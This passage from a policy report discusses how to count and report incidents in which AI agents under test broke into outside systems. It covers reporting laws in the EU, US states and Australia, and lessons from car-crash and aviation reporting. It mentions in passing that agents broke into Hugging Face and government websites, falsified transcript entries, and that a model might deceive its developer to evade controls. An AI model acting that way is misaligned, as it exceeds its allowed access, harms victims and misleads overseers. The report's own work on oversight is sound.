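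The candidates for this role all have drawbacks. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the US government may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could easily get the labs' records, but the labs would then control the evidence of how many incidents they had missed. *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a US group with a broader membership, which includes both AI developers and providers of essential services. However, its purpose is to share information about flaws that AI systems find, not about incidents.

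A national statistics office would probably suit the work better. Many already operate under laws that restrict the release of individual records, and their job doesn't include promoting or punishing AI companies. The office would have to hire security specialists, and it would still need something from each contributor.

| Contributor | What it would supply | What it would give up | Protection it would need |
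|---|---|---|---|
| Labs and evaluators | Every known incident and the amount of testing | Control over which cases outsiders hear about | No penalty for the act of reporting promptly |
| Bug bounty platforms | Reports with signs that somebody had already used the flaw | Some of their clients' confidentiality | Contract terms that permit coded reports |
| Computer emergency response teams | Unexplained break-ins, with their technical traces | Sole control of what victims told them | A legal bar on using the reports against victims |
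| Newsrooms | Published incidents, and whether each story began with a tester or victim | Some information about how a story began | No names, notes or unpublished tips |

A newsroom would provide the least information, but even a short record could expose a source. If only a dozen people at a lab knew of an incident, the entry "tip from an employee" would point to them. The newsroom should therefore say only whether its story began with information from the tester or the victim. The linking body should hold nothing more, because a court could order it to produce its records.

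Victims have other reasons for secrecy. Anthropic withheld the names of government bodies partly because some of them asked it to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A company may worry that customers will sue if they learn that an agent got into its database. Replacing a victim's name with a code doesn't always hide its identity, since anyone who follows the news could recognize the agency in a published entry for "an Australian health agency in June".

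Statistics offices often hide counts below about five so that no one can be identified from them. Applying that rule to every table would ruin an estimate, because the estimate can depend on two or three incidents that appear on several lists. An office could publish the counts of these shared incidents for all countries and sectors together, and hide only the breakdowns by country and sector.

### What the law supplies in December 2026

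As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since passed laws, and other governments have made demands or proposals.

| Rule | Must a tester report harm to an outsider? | To whom, and how fast | Are the data public? |
|---|---|---|---|
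| EU AI Act and code of practice | Sometimes, and lawyers disagree about unreleased models | EU AI Office, "without undue delay"; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only in extreme cases | State emergency services office; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only in extreme cases | The state; 72 hours | No individual reports |
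| US cyber-incident rules | No, the duty falls on certain victims | Federal agencies; 72 hours or four business days | Only filings by listed companies |
| White House instruction | Yes, but with no stated penalty | No recipient named; immediately | No system for publication |
| Australia | No AI-specific duty yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| UK's proposed compact | Not yet | Undecided | Undecided |

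The EU comes closest to requiring a usable list. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). A break-in that causes no obvious damage may fit none of these categories. The voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

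Researchers disagree on whether the EU AI Act covers even the Hugging Face case. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the Act's definition arguably wouldn't cover it, and that the Commission's guidance to count cybersecurity breaches isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the case was reportable but that future cases may not be.

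Lawyers also dispute whether the duty covers models still in testing. It applies once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI says it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports lawyers' view that an exemption for research covers testing. But the Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and "development" would naturally include testing.

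The answer may come from the first enforcement case. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even if every developer complied, the EU's files would undercount incidents. The reporting duty applies to developers, not to evaluators like Irregular or AISI. Developers may also group several similar incidents in one report. act legal's list of required contents includes the dates, the victim, the model and any related near misses, but not the date of discovery or how anyone else learned of the incident.

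Those omissions matter because, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the code requires signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give third parties a way to report incidents. This should make the developers' reports more complete, but it also adds incidents found by journalists and researchers to the developers' list, which would make overlaps with other lists look like independent discoveries.

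Outsiders can't check any of this, because the reports stay with the AI Office. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about DseWiki but would not say when it arrived. The date would show whether OpenAI reported before or after the researchers published.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, and both count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Fischer and Presta judge that no case so far has clearly qualified. They add that New York's law and a similar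 one in Illinois use essentially the same definition. A break-in at a small company could therefore go unreported in all three states.

US cyber-incident rules mostly bind the organisation that suffers an attack. Listed companies must disclose a material incident to investors within four business days of deciding it is material. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours once the agency's rules take effect. Neither requirement produces a report if the victim hasn't noticed the break-in, and the first doesn't cover Hugging Face, which isn't a listed company.

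The White House instruction is broader but vaguer. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic had reported its visa applications and other cases, the leaders of the government's Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which calls disclosure "not optional" but sets out no enforcement or penalties. The statement also doesn't define an incident, so two labs could both comply and still produce lists that researchers can't compare.

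The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. With little extra effort, the system could still also record when problems were discovered and how much testing was done.

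Australia has set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation in 2027. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI emailed Services Australia. A new law could shorten that delay by naming a single recipient for incident reports. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on 30 November that would cover the disclosure of incidents. It creates no duty to disclose yet, because Britain still has to win support for it, which it hopes to do during its G20 presidency in 2027.

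### Common formats and public databases

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover the harm, the people affected and the AI system. The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidance that it wants the AI Act's incident monitoring to match the framework where possible. That guidance concerns high-risk systems, whose providers will report to national authorities under a separate duty (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). It doesn't cover the reports that developers of general-purpose models send to the AI Office.

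A common format would make the EU's reports easier to compare with those from other countries. But a form that covers one incident at a time can't show how much testing took place, and the OECD's framework doesn't require anyone to report. In the OECD's incident monitor, AI writes even the explanation of why an event counts as an incident, so researchers should use the monitor to find cases and take the details from the original accounts.

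The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors decide what to add. Its public incident numbers could serve as shared identifiers for cases already in the news, and a lab or a victim could cite them without joining a new scheme. The database is less useful as a separate list because most of its entries are based on published reports.

### Lessons from cars and aircraft

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and have had five since 2025. NHTSA publishes most of the data in a spreadsheet. One column links reports about the same crash, and others show whether the company learned of it from the vehicle's data, a complaint, the police or the media. Records of agent tests could include both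 kinds of information.

NHTSA doesn't collect miles driven under the order, which makes it hard to compare crash counts between companies. From July 2021 to mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which Tesla reported 273 and Honda 90. NHTSA warned readers not to use these figures to compare the companies. Tesla had many more cars with driver assistance on the road than most companies, and its cars could send crash data automatically, while other companies often had to wait for a customer to complain.

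Even a mandatory report can leave out the worst part of an incident. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian and then dragged her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The omission became known because another agency had seen the full video.

Compulsory reporting can miss many incidents, as it does with ordinary road crashes. US drivers generally have to report crashes that cause injury or more than a certain amount of damage, but NHTSA estimated that in 2019 about 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of crashes that only damaged property were not reported to the police. Mild agent incidents will probably also be underreported more than severe ones, so a single correction for all of them would be wrong.

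Aviation has had a confidential alternative since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe safety problems. NASA runs it, so reports don't go directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, unless a crime or an accident was involved.

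The system has received more than two million reports. Its staff match reports of the same event before removing names, and a register of agent tests would have to follow the same order. But NASA warns that the number of reports is only a minimum for the number of events, since nobody knows what share of events people choose to report.

NASA later tried to measure that share with a survey. From 2001 to 2004, its contractors telephoned about 24,000 pilots and asked what they had experienced, whether or not they had reported it. The Associated Press revealed in 2007 that the survey found at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions in the air and runway incursions as other government systems showed. NASA had refused to release the results, partly because they might harm public confidence in airlines. The rules for agent tests should therefore require whoever holds the data to publish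 the totals, and should be set before anyone knows what those totals are.

### Terms for outside reviewers

METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in shows what access a lab may grant when no law requires it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI first planned two days on site, then invited the reviewers back twice. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model to analyse the material, a benefit they valued at roughly $400,000.

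OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, except the general scope and terms of the review. In return, the reviewers could state whether it had removed anything important. They reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. This arrangement would also work well for an estimate, because a lab could protect a victim's name but couldn't hide that it had removed something.

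The reviewers also checked how complete their set of transcripts was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message board activity. The transcripts themselves had gaps, and about 7 per cent contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments.

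The terms were much less suited to counting incidents. The reviewers agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. None of the questions covered whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack or the message board, so they couldn't show how often its other tests went wrong. The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They had too much to read, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught errors in its analysis and expected they had missed others.

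METR's later agreement with Anthropic fixes some of this. It widens the range of transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the reviewers. Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but any extension beyond eight weeks needs both sides' consent. An agreement designed to produce an estimate would also let reviewers draw their own random sample from every kind of test and publish the resulting counts without the lab's approval.

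### Would mandatory reporting make estimation needless?

A strict reporting law could quickly make the trial estimate obsolete. If every tester had to search all its logs, and checks with planted incidents showed that the searches found nearly all of them, regulators could add up the reported incidents and would have little need for multiple-systems estimation.

No current law requires testers to search their old logs for incidents. A duty to report covers only what a tester knows, and Anthropic didn't know about its January break-in for seven months. That delay would not have violated a 15-day reporting deadline that began on discovery, however severe the incident. Severe penalties for known incidents might even discourage testers from searching old logs, unless the law also required the search.

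Estimation can also show whether a reporting law works. Suppose independent audits at a sample of labs find 50 incidents that the law covered, and the labs had reported 30 of them before the audits. Labs would then be reporting about 60 per cent of the incidents the law covers, with a 95 per cent interval of 45 to 74 per cent. Without such audits, a fall in reports could mean either safer tests or less reporting.

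### Would wider reporting punish the candid?

Events in 2026 give labs some reason to fear this. Anthropic approached the US government on its own initiative in October, and the task force responded with a public statement about "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents that a lab would not have had without doing a search. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for more.

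The EU's rules already offer some protection, since reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Lawmakers could add a version of the aviation rule, with lighter penalties for accidental incidents that a tester reports promptly and full penalties for those it conceals. This protection shouldn't remove the duty to warn victims or repair damage.

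In the US, such a rule would offer labs less than it offers pilots. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal computer crime law requires intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own, so labs may already face little legal penalty. They mostly risk losing reputation and political goodwill, which no safe harbour covers. Publishing rates alongside the share of logs each tester reviewed would help more, because readers could see when a low count came from a lab that had checked few of its logs. Requiring every tester to report would also remove the advantage labs now get from staying silent.
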